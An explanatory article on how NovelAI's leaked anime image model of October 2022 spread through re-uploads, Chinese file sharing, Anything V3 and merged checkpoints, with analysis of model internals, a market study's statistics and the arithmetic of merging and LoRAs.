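# How the leaked NovelAI image model spread through open anime model communities

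## The leaked files and their first copies

The NovelAI leak was the theft and public release in early October 2022 of the source code and image models of NovelAI, a subscription website owned by the American company Anlatan. NovelAI had sold AI-assisted story writing since 2021, and on 3 October 2022 it added a generator that turned written prompts into anime pictures. Three days later, the company announced on Twitter that an intruder had broken into its private code repository on GitHub. In December, it was still unclear how the intruder got in. The stolen models soon circulated as a torrent, a download that users' computers share in pieces without a central server. Some accounts date the theft and the torrent to 6 or 7 October, and at least one dates them to 8 October.

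Anyone with the files and a suitable graphics card could now run the model for free, less than a week after it had gone on sale. NovelAI calls that model V1. The company's current documentation, *Image Generation Models*, lists V5 as the newest.

### Stable Diffusion and its checkpoints

NovelAI built V1 from Stable Diffusion, an image model that Stability AI had released to the public on 22 August 2022. In the blog entry *Monday, 22nd August 2022*, the programmer Willison (2022) described Stable Diffusion as similar to OpenAI's DALL-E, except that anyone could have it.

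Stable Diffusion has three parts. A text encoder, CLIP, converts the prompt into lists of numbers. The largest part, the U-Net, works on a compressed version of the picture. It starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each of several dozen steps, guided by the encoded prompt. The last part, the VAE (variational autoencoder), expands the compressed picture into pixels. Because the VAE does a separate job, people often share it as a separate file and swap one VAE for another.

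Such a model stores what it learned in training in its weights, about a billion numbers in this case, and a checkpoint is a file that holds all of them. In imaginAIry's *Q&A with Emad Mostaque*, a transcript from October 2022, Stability AI's founder said that training Stable Diffusion took 150,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips, at about $4 an hour. That comes to about $600,000, or 24 days on 256 chips. The resulting file was about two gigabytes. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on new data, can cost far less. Mostaque's example was DreamBooth, a method for teaching a model one new subject, which took about 15 minutes on a single A100. NovelAI's fine-tuning was a much larger job, but it also started from a model that had already been through the expensive general training.

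A checkpoint is therefore expensive to train but easy to copy. Each copy is complete and works offline, without an account, password or connection to the company that trained it, even after its source has disappeared. A company can ask a website to delete the file, but it cannot remove copies from private hard drives, and anyone who has one can upload it again. Mostaque mentioned that Stability AI's own weights had leaked earlier, when the company first gave them to academic researchers.

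### What NovelAI had changed

NovelAI's subscribers noticed the difference from plain Stable Diffusion at once. In a Reddit launch thread opened by NovelAI's community manager, ainiwaffles, one user called the new model "insanely" better than Stable Diffusion 1.4. Others reported that hands no longer looked monstrous, and that a character kept the same hairstyle and eye colour from one picture to the next. These were first impressions from paying fans, but one of them ranked NovelAI's separate model for furries, human-like animal characters, a little below a free rival.

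Much of the improvement probably came from the data. NovelAI trained on Danbooru, a site where users post anime art and label what is in each picture with short tags from a fixed vocabulary, such as the character, artist, clothes and pose. Stable Diffusion had learned from web captions, which are often vague or unrelated to the picture. *Illustrious* (2024), a paper on a later anime model, puts the Danbooru dataset at over 8 million images.

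Many of those pictures were reposts from Pixiv and Twitter, and illustrators objected that a company was charging money for a model trained on their work without consent. Danbooru said that it had no connection with NovelAI and did not condone what it was doing. In the launch thread, a subscriber asked for a version to run at home, and another replied that people would pass it on. A third thought it "slimy" to train on free art and volunteers' tags and then keep the model from the people who had supplied them.

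NovelAI also changed how the model was trained, and described the changes in a blog post, *NovelAI Improvements on Stable Diffusion*, within days of the theft. Stable Diffusion's text encoder, CLIP, processes a prompt in a stack of layers, and Stable Diffusion uses the output of the last one. NovelAI used the second-to-last layer instead, because the values shift abruptly in the last layer, just before CLIP condenses them into a single short summary for comparing texts with images. One test prompt was "Hatsune Miku, Red Dress", after a pop character with turquoise hair. For part of the training, the red of the dress spread into her hair and eyes, more so when the model used the last layer. With the earlier layer, the model learned sooner which colour belonged to which object. Anyone who runs the model has to use the same layer, and in its later model card for V1, NovelAI tells users to set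 "CLIP skip" to 2.

The company also dealt with the shape of the training pictures. Stable Diffusion had trained on squares of 512 by 512 pixels, and the usual way to get a square from a tall picture is to cut out the middle. Models trained like this tend to draw people without heads or feet. The crop can also make the text false: a picture with the tag "crown" may lose the crown along with the king's head. NovelAI's remedy was to sort pictures by shape into groups, or buckets. The program went through widths from 256 to 1024 pixels in steps of 64, and for each width *w* it took the greatest height *h* that satisfied

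*w* × *h* ≤ 512 × 768, with *h* ≤ 1024.

A width of 512 gives a height of 768. The program then repeated this with width and height swapped, added the old square, and put each picture into the bucket whose proportions were closest to its own. Each batch came from one bucket, since a model can only process pictures together if they are the same size. Pictures were still cropped somewhat, but usually by less than 32 pixels.

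Long lists of tags soon exceed Stable Diffusion's limit of 75 tokens, the word fragments into which CLIP divides a prompt. NovelAI raised the limit to 225 by encoding the prompt in three pieces and joining the results. It also trained hypernetworks, small add-on networks that adjust how the U-Net responds to the prompt without changing the main weights. The post gives examples for most of these changes but no tests that isolate each one, so nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed.

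*NovelAI Diffusion V3*, a user's guide from December 2023, summarises training details that were in the stolen source code but that NovelAI had not advertised. Each training picture's caption was a selection of its Danbooru tags in random order. The code filtered out tags that named artists. It also excluded comics, probably because Danbooru has so many that they would have crowded out single illustrations. The guide is anonymous and second-hand, but it fits NovelAI's own remarks about tag-based prompts. The training details also explain why prompts for the leaked model were lists of tags, whereas Stable Diffusion took sentences, and why the model had never learned to connect a style with an illustrator's name.

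Another habit was to begin nearly every prompt with "masterpiece". When a newcomer asked about it in the launch thread, ainiwaffles answered that the tag drew on higher-quality data. According to a guess in the guide, NovelAI had derived such quality tags from the scores Danbooru's users gave to pictures.

### The files by name

The torrent contained several versions of the model. LibreSD later posted a set of them on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, in a repository titled *NovelAI* that shows their names and sizes. The files whose names begin with "animefull" come from training on NovelAI's full dataset. The "sfw" in "animesfw" stands for "safe for work", and these files presumably correspond to the Curated model that the paid service offered alongside the Full one. Users in the launch thread who wanted nudity told each other to pick Full. "Latest" and "prevgood" seem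 to be a developer's names for the newest saved state and an earlier one worth keeping.

| File | Size | Probable contents |
|---|---|---|
| animefull-final-pruned | 4.27 GB | one set of weights, full precision |
| animefull-latest, animefull-prevgood | 7.7 GB each | the same, plus a second copy of the U-Net |
| animesfw-final-pruned | 2.13 GB | one set of weights, half precision |
| animesfw-latest, animesfw-prevgood | 3.85 GB each | the same, plus a second copy of the U-Net |
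| animevae.pt | 823 MB | the VAE, with leftovers from training |

Pruning a checkpoint means deleting the data needed only for training. Training software commonly keeps two copies of the U-Net, one with the current weights and one with a running average of them, which is steadier. Generating images requires only one copy. LibreSD doesn't explain the file sizes, but arithmetic supports this explanation. The first generation of Stable Diffusion has about 860 million weights in the U-Net, 123 million in the text encoder and 84 million in the VAE. At four bytes each, these take up 4.27 GB, and a second U-Net adds 3.44 GB, for a total of 7.7 GB. The animesfw files are half as large because they store each number in two bytes, which loses some precision but rarely makes a visible difference in the images.

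The VAE file also looks unpruned. Its weights should take up about 335 MB, and Hugging Face's scanner found a component of a training program inside the file. Whoever took these files seems to have copied the developers' working folders, including unfinished versions. Animefull-final-pruned was the convenient choice for anyone who wanted to use the model because it was the smallest complete version of the Full model.

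### Free interfaces and Stability AI's reaction

Running a checkpoint requires a program, and most hobbyists already had one in the Stable Diffusion web UI, a free interface by a developer who goes by AUTOMATIC1111. On 10 October, novelai.dev's *新闻* ("News"), a Chinese community log that drew on an anonymous English digest, reported that the interface's newest version would start on a graphics card with only 4 GB of memory.

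After the leak, AUTOMATIC1111 added support for hypernetworks so that the stolen ones would work in the program. According to novelai.dev, an administrator of the Stable Diffusion community asked him to remove the feature because a core NovelAI developer believed the code must have come from the leak. He refused, saying that he had written it himself based on open-source work published in December 2021, and that the idea was not unique to NovelAI. He also said that NovelAI had used some of his code. The administrators then banned him from the community's Discord server.

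In the session that imaginAIry transcribed, Mostaque took responsibility for the ban. He said that Stability AI had a strict policy against supporting stolen code and that users who relied on such code risked legal liability. He denied any commercial partnership with NovelAI. He partly agreed with AUTOMATIC1111's counter-accusation, saying that NovelAI had acknowledged copying some openly licensed code, withdrawn it when told, and apologised. Mostaque also said that he had relied on messages he would not make public, so an outsider cannot check whether AUTOMATIC1111 copied anything. The two accounts agree on the order of events.

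The ban had little effect on the software. Stability AI left the web UI on GitHub, as Mostaque pointed out, and told people who disliked the decision to form communities elsewhere. According to novelai.dev, the web UI gained a setting on 11 October that brought its pictures closer to those of NovelAI's official service. Two days later, the moderators of Reddit's Stable Diffusion forum dropped the program from their pinned guide, but development continued. The feature list in AUTOMATIC1111's *Stable Diffusion web UI* eventually included CLIP skip, hypernetworks and a choice of VAE, which together cover what the leaked files required.

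### Takedowns and re-uploads

By 19 October, links to various models were failing, and novelai.dev asked readers with spare capacity to provide backups. Meanwhile, Anlatan was sending takedown notices under American copyright law. A hostile discussion thread on Hugging Face, *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い* ("suspected copyright infringement"), reproduces two notices sent to Google on 12 November 2022. They concern notebooks that gave out the leaked checkpoints on Colab, Google's service for running code on rented machines. The person who started the thread used the notices against the uploader of Anything V3, a popular later model, but they do not mention that model.

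On 30 November, Anlatan (2022) asked GitHub to remove a repository that linked to the leaked software and contained a copy of the company's server code. Anlatan had caught the same user once before. It also had to list 23 forks, copies that other people had made under their own accounts, because GitHub treats each fork as a separate repository. Sixteen of the forks had "NovelAI" in their names where the original repository had "ImageAI", so its owner had probably renamed it after most of the copies were made.

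The files stayed on Hugging Face long enough to become ordinary downloads. LibreSD posted nineteen files, including hypernetworks, under an open licence it had no right to grant. It had converted the checkpoints to safetensors, a format that, unlike the older one, cannot hide malicious code. Another account, deepghs, posted animefull-latest in the older format and in a version for diffusers, Hugging Face's software library, which stores a model as a folder of separate parts. deepghs described the files as the "officially leaked models from NovelAI".

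Neither conversion involves training, and the converted models produce essentially the same pictures. But each converted file has a new checksum, the digital fingerprint that websites use to recognise exact duplicates, so a search for the original's checksum would miss both copies.

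## Anything V3 and the model's spread in China

The leaked model also spread quickly in China, where few people had been able to use an image generator before. Policy, language and payment restrictions kept Chinese users away from foreign services, according to *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023). NovelAI's subscription cost $10 to $25 a month, but the leaked file required no foreign account or bank card.

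China probably had an image generator of its own before October 2022, although Zhang and colleagues write that it had none. Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, had an image model called ERNIE-ViLG, and *SD RESOURCE GOLDMINE 2*, questianon's English-language log of Stable Diffusion news, listed a demo of it on 1 November 2022. Still, few people seem to have been using such tools. Zhang and colleagues concluded from Baidu searches for "AI painting", Stable Diffusion and NovelAI that the technology had not yet affected Chinese art markets when the leak happened.

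Much of the sharing went through Baidu Netdisk, a storage service where users upload a file and pass on a link with a short password. On 23 October, novelai.dev relayed a report that "a certain -du", meaning Baidu, seemed to be blocking NovelAI's models. Two weeks later, questianon was still listing a Baidu folder named "NovelAI", so any block was incomplete or easy to avoid. Chinese users also worked on making checkpoints easier to share. One told questianon about software that cut a file to about 2 GB by storing its numbers at half precision. Others were testing a way to send only the differences between a newly trained model and its original.

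Prompts still relied on English tags, so Chinese users wrote guides to help. One was 元素法典 (roughly "Codex of the Elements"), a book of prompts kept on Tencent Docs, an online word processor. A Japanese reader's notes on Scrapbox list versions from 23 and 29 October and a volume 2.5 from 20 November. The reader noticed that the book's notation for emphasis differed from NovelAI's and guessed that its writers had used the leaked model. This is plausible because NovelAI's website used curly brackets for emphasis, while the Stable Diffusion web UI used round ones.

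### The first three versions of Anything

Anything, the best-known descendant of the leaked model, came out of the same circle. Its author, Yuno779, described its origins on the model-sharing site Civitai, and *AnythigV5Ink, AnythigV5PrtRE*, a page with a converted copy of a later version, reproduces the Chinese text with a rough English translation. The project began as a joke in the prompt book's author group. Its Chinese name, 万象熔炉 (roughly "furnace of all things"), is the title of the book's volume 1.5. Yuno779 made the first version by merging every anime model then available into a single checkpoint, which fit the name. For versions 2.1 and 3.0, Yuno779 used only some of those models, to avoid bad pictures.

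Yuno779 did not know about Hugging Face or Civitai at the time and uploaded the files only to Baidu Netdisk. Other people shared them elsewhere. V2.1 and V3 appeared in questianon's log on 7 or 8 November, with a link to an article on the Chinese video site Bilibili. Yuno779 learned of the model's spread when a member of a group on QQ, Tencent's messaging service, asked whether Yuno779 had made the model in the news. By then it was on several large platforms.

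questianon's log rated V3 above NovelAI's model for detail in characters and backgrounds, but warned that it could "overfry" a picture. The suggested remedy was to lower the CFG scale, the setting for how strongly the prompt steers the image. By 10 November, the makers of Waifu Diffusion, another anime model, were promising that their next version would replace all current models, "including NAI and anything.ckpt".

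*ACertainThing*, JosephusCheung's model card for a rival model, gives a less flattering explanation for V3's success. It describes V3 as overfitted, meaning that its pictures tended to repeat a narrow range of features whatever the prompt. JosephusCheung thought people liked V3 because they got attractive pictures from badly written prompts. Consistent with this, Yuno779 later wrote that V5 needed precise prompts and more than "1girl", the Danbooru tag for a single female character. *The Best Stable Diffusion Anime Models (Comparison)*, a guide by the user Kev, adds that Yuno779 recommended V3 to beginners because they would probably get better-looking pictures from it.

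In China, marketing accounts and bloggers promoted V3 as "the best model", with what Yuno779 called "patriotic marketing". Yuno779 gives no examples, but presumably the accounts presented V3 as a Chinese achievement, which was odd because its author was open about having merged it from other models. Sellers then bundled the free model with software and other models and sold the bundles to beginners. Yuno779 strongly objected to both the hype and the sales.

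### Linaqruf's copy

Baidu Netdisk was awkward for people outside China. questianon's log included instructions for downloading without an account or a text-message check, and for getting more than 100 kilobytes a second, a speed at which a 4 GB file takes about 11 hours. The log also linked to a much easier source, Linaqruf's Hugging Face repository *anything-v3.0*, which offered the same model as an ordinary download.

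The uploader announced Anything V3 in *Welcome to sdupdates Discussions!*, a thread on the GitHub page of questianon's project, and asked for it to be added to the list. The message described V3 as a "Chinese NAI Resume Training Model" and included a comparison of its images with those from animefull-final-pruned. The repository held the full checkpoint, a pruned one and a VAE. The writer was almost certainly Linaqruf, because questianon's log credits the repository's owner with the same pruning.

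Yuno779, who made the model, says that somebody else put it on Hugging Face with permission, because Yuno779 knew no English. This is hard to reconcile with the QQ story, in which Yuno779 heard about the copies only after they had spread. Perhaps Yuno779 gave permission afterwards, or was thinking of a later upload.

Linaqruf's repository became the usual source for V3, and Yuno779's own Civitai page linked to it. PaddleNLP's *anything-v3.0@fastdeploy Files*, a page in the documentation of a Baidu software library, lists a converted version under Linaqruf's name. The model had left China through Baidu's file storage and returned in Baidu's documentation under a foreign uploader's name. V1 and V2 spread less widely, and Kev describes them as hard to find outside Chinese forums.

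Other services built on the copy. Linaqruf had also posted a variant with a better VAE, and cjwbw offered one, *anything-v3-better-vae*, on Replicate, a website that runs models on rented computers. Users ran that version 3.5 million times, though one busy app could account for many of those runs.

Linaqruf later cleared out the main repository and removed the variant. In *What happened*, starwarrior returned to find an empty description page, only a couple of recorded changes and a model that no longer gave the same results. The results had changed because the VAE was missing. In *Please bring back the better VAE model?*, anujn asked for the deleted variant back, having made it "a huge part" of a service. Replies to both pointed to "Anything-Preservation", a repository where another user had kept the old files. The clear-out probably happened before 3 February 2023, because Hugging Face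 numbers threads in order and these two, numbers 5 and 7, come before number 11, which dates from that day. In number 11, *Upload 2 files*, gl198976 (2023) offered to restore the VAE and the better-VAE checkpoint, but Linaqruf closed the request on 16 February without adding them.

In July 2026, the repository still listed V3 in three sizes, but visitors had to log in and agree to share their contact details before downloading anything.

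### V4, V5 and a change of base

Yuno779 became aware of the problems with merged models and stopped after V3. Somebody else made versions 4.0 and 4.5. Yuno779 asked not to be associated with them and called them extremely poor both for making pictures and as a base for training. According to Kev's guide, users considered both versions "fake", and the pictures from them looked very different.

People adopted V4 because of its name alone. ARC Lab, a research group at Tencent, offered it in a demo until multimodalart, a Hugging Face employee, had it removed with the request *Remove anything-v4* because the uploader had deleted the model. Users had little reason to be suspicious of an unfamiliar account, since they had also got V3 from someone other than its author. They couldn't tell from the account that a different person had made V4.

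Yuno779 eventually returned with V5 and with V3.2++, also called Ink, which was meant to replace V3. Yuno779 regarded V3.2++ as more than a merge because it had received its own training. The first round of training used many pictures from Niji, Midjourney's anime model, and the second used pictures from Stable Diffusion models. For most purposes, Yuno779 recommended a pruned version of V5 instead.

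### Whether V3 contains the leaked model

Yuno779 does not list the models used in V3, but says that V1 contained every anime model that could be found. V1 therefore very likely included the leaked NovelAI model, which was widely discussed at the time. V3 was more selective, so V1's contents alone do not establish whether V3 also included it.

Yuno779 came closer to admitting a link to NovelAI's model in a remark about LoRAs, small add-on files that work best on checkpoints related to the one they come from. Yuno779 warned that V3.2++ was built on "other" base models, so LoRAs for NovelAI's model and its descendants gave terrible pictures with it, and recommended V5 to anyone who wanted to use more LoRAs. The obvious reading is that the rest of the series was based on NovelAI's model, though Yuno779 was comparing V3.2++ with V5, and applying the comparison to V3 is an inference.

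Other people said outright that Anything V3 came from the leaked NovelAI model. In questianon's log, V3 is "a Chinese finetune/training continuation of NAI", which is close to the description in the GitHub announcement, and Kev also calls it a fine-tune of the leaked model. They contradict Yuno779, the model's author, who describes merging and not training, but they agree on the source. None of them explains how they knew, and the log's description may simply come from the uploader. The GitHub announcement shows what the uploader believed about a file that someone else had made, though *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い* presents it as the publisher's confession to copyright infringement.

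The only exact match between Anything V3 and the leaked NovelAI model is the VAE. The leaked VAE, posted by a1079602570 (*animefull-final-pruned / animevae.pt*), has a SHA-256 checksum beginning with f921fb3f. Two files named "Anything-V3.0.vae.pt" have exactly the same checksum, one posted by pedx78 (*var_pruned / vae / Anything-V3.0.vae.pt*) and the other by cdefghijkl (*utusan-iblis / Anything-V3.0.vae.pt*). The VAE that circulated as Anything V3's was therefore NovelAI's under a new name. Because VAEs can be swapped between models, this doesn't establish where V3's U-Net or text encoder came from.

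The rest of the model can be compared statistically with a program JosephusCheung wrote to estimate how similar two checkpoints are. *calc rvc model similarity*, a script for voice models based on that program, illustrates the method. It feeds random numbers through both models' attention layers, which decide which parts of the input affect each other, and compares the results. In one comparison with JosephusCheung's program, V3 scored 98.3% against NovelAI's model and 84.1% against Stable Diffusion 1.4. These percentages do not measure how much of one model is in another. NovelAI's model and Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 83.8% against each other, and Waifu Diffusion 1.3.5 scored 95.5% against NovelAI's model.

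Linaqruf's three checkpoints are the same sizes as files from the leak, but any first-generation Stable Diffusion model saved in the same ways would be too, so the match doesn't help show where V3 came from. The author's remarks, the similarity score and the shared VAE still make it very likely that V3 contains the leaked model. Only Yuno779 could say how much of the leaked model is in V3 and what else went into it.

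### Prices and orders on Mihuashi

Zhang and colleagues used the leak to study how image generators affected the market for commissioned art. Their data came from Mihuashi, a Chinese platform where customers post an order with a description and a price range, then choose among the artists who offer to do it. The researchers collected 197,068 orders from January 2022 to February 2023 and dropped 408 with implausibly high prices. They used the lower end of the customer's range as the price of each order, so the study measures what customers proposed to pay, not what they paid.

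The main comparison uses only two of the platform's categories. One is "tachie", full-body drawings of a standing character, which is the kind of picture NovelAI's model was good at. The other is wallpapers, which the researchers thought it could not do well. Going by the average number of orders a week, the two together have about 15,600 orders, or 8% of the total. The method, difference-in-differences, takes the change in tachie after the leak and subtracts the change in wallpapers over the same period. If both categories would otherwise have moved in parallel, the remainder is the effect of the leak. The equation is

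*y*ᵢₜ = *α*ᵢ + *δ*ₜ + *β* · treatedᵢ · afterₜ + *ε*ᵢₜ

where *y* is the price, number of orders or revenue in category *i* and week *t*. The term *α* absorbs lasting differences between the categories, *δ* absorbs whatever affects both in a given week, and *ε* is the unexplained remainder. The effect of the leak is *β*, which counts only for tachie after the leak.

By this measure, the average price of tachie fell by 646 yuan (about $92), while the category gained 140 orders and 56,674 yuan of revenue a week. To get percentages, the researchers repeated the calculation with logarithms and reported that prices fell by 64%, orders rose by 121% and revenue rose by 56%. These percentages are wrong because a coefficient *β* in such a model means multiplication by *e*^*β*, and it can be read directly as a percentage only when it is close to zero.

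| Outcome | Coefficient | Reported change | Correct change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price | −0.643 | −64% | −47% |
| Number of orders | 1.21 | +121% | +235% |
| Revenue | 0.567 | +56% | +76% |

The mistake is clear from multiplying the average price by the number of orders, which gives revenue. If the price fell to 36% of its old level and orders rose to 221% of theirs, revenue would have dropped by about 20%, yet the study reports a large increase. The corrected figures are consistent with each other.

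The claim that all three effects are statistically significant at the 1% level is also unsupported. The study's standard errors for the logarithmic coefficients are around 10⁻¹⁵, which is zero apart from computer rounding. The researchers grouped the errors by category, a method that needs many groups, but they had only two. With two categories and a separate term for each week, the amounts the model leaves unexplained in the two categories are exact opposites, so the formula gives zero for any data. Prices and orders may well have changed because of the leak, but these standard errors don't measure how likely it is that the changes had some other cause.

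Most of the growth came from orders for personal use. Converted correctly, their number rose about nineteenfold, while commercial orders rose by 48%. A jump that large could come from cheap AI pictures, but also from a change in how Mihuashi promoted or labelled personal orders. Wallpapers are also an imperfect comparison, because image generators may have affected them too. The study's own example of an order is a background for a VTuber, a streamer who appears as an animated character, and an anime model could help make one. If generators did affect wallpapers, the comparison would probably understate their effect.

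Zhang and colleagues found that artists who had registered before October 2022 completed 97% of the orders after the leak, and concluded that newcomers using AI had not displaced human artists. But the data do not show who used AI, and artists with older accounts could also have downloaded the model. The study also does not report what share of orders newly registered artists normally win in their first five months. If that share is usually around 3%, the 97% figure is weak evidence for the conclusion.

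The study also cannot separate the effect of NovelAI's model from the effects of other anime models. Anything V3 came out about a month after the leak, and by the end of February 2023, when the data end, customers and artists in China had several other anime models to choose from.

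## How the leaked model was merged into others

Yuno779 made the first Anything by merging, which requires no training pictures and very little computing power. AUTOMATIC1111's Stable Diffusion web UI had a tab for merging. The user picked two or three checkpoints and set a number, and the program saved the result as a new checkpoint of the same kind.

### The arithmetic of a merge

The two common operations are weighted sum and add difference. AUTOMATIC1111 defines them in the merging tab, where A, B and C are checkpoints and *m* is a multiplier:

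weighted sum = (1 − *m*) × A + *m* × B

add difference = A + *m* × (B − C)

The program applies the formula to each weight separately. If a weight is 0.40 in A and 0.60 in B, a weighted sum with *m* = 0.25 makes it 0.45.

Add difference moves something one model has learned into another. B is usually a fine-tuned model and C the model it was trained from, so B − C is what the fine-tuning changed. ComfyUI Wiki's *ComfyUI Model Merging Examples*, a guide to another interface, gives the example of inpainting, or redrawing a selected part of a picture. Subtracting the base model from a version trained for inpainting leaves a difference that can turn an ordinary model into an inpainting model.

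Either formula takes three arithmetic operations per weight, or about three billion for a first-generation Stable Diffusion checkpoint. An ordinary processor can do that in seconds, less time than it takes to read and write the files. The web UI did the work in the computer's main memory, so the graphics card hardly mattered. *Yet Another /hbg/ Training Rentry*, an anonymous guide from a community that makes anime models, separates merging from fine-tuning on this basis. Unlike merging, fine-tuning uses example pictures to calculate corrections to the weights.

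### Why an average of two models works

Hobbyists could merge the leaked model with their own by averaging the weights because most of these models had a common origin. NovelAI had trained its model on top of Stable Diffusion 1.4, and most hobbyists also started from 1.4 or its close relative 1.5. Fine-tuning changed each weight only a little, so it kept roughly the same role in all these models. Averaging usually fails for networks trained from different random starting points, because the weights at the same position in each are unrelated, even if the networks do the same job.

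Amazon researchers later worked out the mathematics. Biggs, Seshadri and colleagues, in *Diffusion Soup* (2024), write *w* for the weights of the common ancestor, Δᵢ for the change that fine-tuning made in model *i*, and *ε* for the noise that a model predicts in a picture. If the changes are small, the prediction depends on them almost linearly:

*ε*(*w* + Δᵢ) ≈ *ε*(*w*) + ∇*ε*(*w*) · Δᵢ

For shares *k*ᵢ that add up to 1, it follows that

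*ε*(*w* + Σ *k*ᵢΔᵢ) ≈ Σ *k*ᵢ *ε*(*w* + Δᵢ).

The left side is the merged model's prediction, and the right side is the average of the separate models' predictions. Running the merged model therefore gives approximately the same result as running all the models at every step and averaging their predictions, but takes only as much compute as running one.

When models are merged in equal shares, the merged model produces pictures according to the geometric mean of the separate models' probabilities. A geometric mean multiplies the probabilities, so a picture that one model would almost never produce remains unlikely in the merge. The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 separately on nine categories, such as animals, food and vehicles, with about a thousand pictures for each. The plain average of the nine models scored 0.45 on Image Reward, a measure of what people prefer, compared with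 0.34 for a single model trained on all the pictures.

NovelAI's model was trained on millions of pictures and had probably moved much further from its ancestor than these nine, so the approximation is less reliable for hobbyists' merges. In 2022 the hobbyists had no such theory and judged their merges by the pictures they produced. Biggs and colleagues acknowledge that the AI art community had been averaging weights long before their paper.

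Averaging weights requires models of the same design. SDXL, Stability AI's next widely used model, is larger and has two text encoders, so its weights have no counterparts in the leaked checkpoint and the two could not be averaged.

### Nutmeg-mix and berrymix

The Hugging Face page *Any(thing) Mix(es)* offers nine merges, with a recipe for each. Eight of them contain Anything V3, but only nutmeg-mix also lists NovelAI's model by name. Its recipe starts with the leaked model and adds 5% each of four others in turn: Stable Diffusion 1.5, F222, r34_e4 and SmirkingFace. Apart from Stable Diffusion, these are mostly models for nude or sexual images.

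Each addition leaves 95% of the previous mixture, so after four additions the leaked model makes up 0.95⁴, or 81%, of the total. The last step blends 30% of this mixture with 70% of Anything V3.

| Ingredient | Calculation | Share of nutmeg-mix |
|---|---|---|
| Anything V3 | 0.7 | 70.0% |
| Leaked NovelAI model | 0.3 × 0.95⁴ | 24.4% |
| SmirkingFace | 0.3 × 0.05 | 1.5% |
| r34_e4 | 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.95 | 1.4% |
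| F222 | 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.95² | 1.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.95³ | 1.3% |

The 24% includes only what the maker of nutmeg-mix added directly. Anything V3, which makes up 70% of the mix, very likely contains the leaked model too. If the leaked model's share of Anything V3 is *s*, its total share of nutmeg-mix is 24% + 70% × *s*. That total is between 24%, if Anything V3 contains none of the leaked model, and 94%, if it contains nothing else.

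Some makers of newer merges do this calculation for their users. Mythspire's *SweetTooth V1 (merge)*, for example, gives an "effective" composition for a merge of models from the Illustrious family. One blend makes up 70% of the result and is itself 60% a model called CopyCat, so CopyCat's share is 42%. These figures apply only to the U-Net, because the text encoder and the VAE come entirely from CopyCat.

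The recipe for berrymix V3 uses add difference, so its numbers don't work as percentages. The maker mixed 5% of Stable Diffusion 1.5 into Anything V3, added the whole difference between F222 and Stable Diffusion 1.5, and blended the result with 25% of r34_e4. Multiplied out, this gives

berrymix V3 = 0.7125 × Anything V3 + 0.75 × F222 + 0.25 × r34_e4 − 0.7125 × Stable Diffusion 1.5.

The coefficients still add up to 1, but one is negative and the other three total 1.7125. The formula is equivalent to starting with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and adding 71% of Anything V3's difference from it, 75% of F222's and 25% of r34_e4's. A weighted sum could not have kept so much of both Anything V3 and F222.

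### Shares of weights and effects on the picture

A model's influence on the image can differ from its share of the merged weights, even when the shares add up to 100%. At the same share, a model whose weights differ greatly from Stable Diffusion's affects the result more than one whose weights barely differ. The changes from two models can also reinforce each other or cancel out. The prompt matters too, because Danbooru tags draw more on what the leaked model learned than ordinary English sentences do.

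A recipe in WarriorMama777's *OrangeMixs*, a collection of merges popular in Japan, is an extreme case. To make the second version of a model called AbyssOrangeMix2, WarriorMama777 took the first and added

0.3 × (animefull − NovelAI sfw).

Both files in the brackets come from the leak. Subtracting the "safe for work" model from the full one leaves roughly what only the full model learned, which is mostly nudity. This step is meant to change the pictures, even though its coefficients, +0.3 and −0.3, add up to a net share of zero.

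For the third version, WarriorMama777 added 0.3 × (Gape60 − animefull), where Gape60 is a more explicit model. The subtraction cancels the +0.3 × animefull already in the formula, so animefull drops out even though the maker used it twice. Animefull very likely still influences the result through Anything V3, the main model in the merge, and through Gape60 if that model descends from animefull, as the subtraction suggests.

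WarriorMama777 made AbyssOrangeMix2 by combining Anything V3 with BasilMix, a realistic model, to get realistic anatomy with an anime face. Each of the U-Net's 25 blocks has its own mixing ratio. Seven blocks come entirely from Anything V3, eight entirely from BasilMix, and ten are blends. The ratios average 52% for BasilMix, but the blocks differ in size and in what they do, so the average is a poor guide to how the pictures look.

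Merging could also damage a model. Besides its learned weights, a checkpoint contains a list of whole numbers that mark the positions of words in the prompt, and rounding errors during averaging can change these numbers. WarriorMama777 checked the collection for this fault and found one wrong position in every model in the EerieOrangeMix series.

WarriorMama777 acknowledges in a note on the model card that many of the merges use NovelAI's model, that the model is a leak, and that this "should be watched carefully".

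### LoRAs and the leaked family

LoRAs gave people a reason to keep using the leaked model and its relatives. A LoRA stores a change to a checkpoint's weights in compressed form, as two narrow matrices for each layer it affects. If *W* is a layer's weights, *D* and *U* are the two matrices and *s* is a strength that the user sets, the layer becomes

*W*′ = *W* + *s* × *D* × *U*.

A 768 by 768 layer has 589,824 weights. If *D* has eight columns and *U* has eight rows, together they contain only 12,288 numbers. A LoRA of this kind can take up about 11 MB, compared with several gigabytes for a checkpoint.

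The formula works with any *W* of the right size, but training adjusts *D* and *U* to suit one *W*. The same change has nearly the same effect on a closely related model but may spoil the picture on a distant one. Yuno779 warned against using LoRAs for NovelAI's model with V3.2++, and also wrote in *AnythigV5Ink, AnythigV5PrtRE* that LoRAs trained on V3.2++ would be useless on most other checkpoints. This suggests that most anime checkpoints then in use were closer to NovelAI's model than to the base of V3.2++.

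In March 2023, a user called alea31415 tested this more systematically. The user trained add-ons for the same anime characters and illustrators' styles on more than a dozen models, including NovelAI's, then loaded them into the other models and compared the pictures. Characters usually transferred unless the two models were very different. Styles transferred best between closely related models. Plain Stable Diffusion was so different from NovelAI's model that even characters did not transfer.

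The guide *A Certain Theory for LoRa Transfer* (alea31415, 2023) recommends training LoRAs on the leaked model or ACertainty, another anime model, if users will want to change the style by switching checkpoints. It advises against training on Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5 for anime, except at the scale of Waifu Diffusion.

alea31415's explanation treats a merge as the leaked model plus a "style vector", the merge's own additions. A LoRA trained on the leaked model has never had to deal with those additions, so it leaves them alone, and the character appears in the merge's style. A LoRA trained on the merge itself may partly counteract them and will take that correction along to other checkpoints. This is a reasonable account, but alea31415 judged the results by eye and warned that different training pictures or settings could change them.

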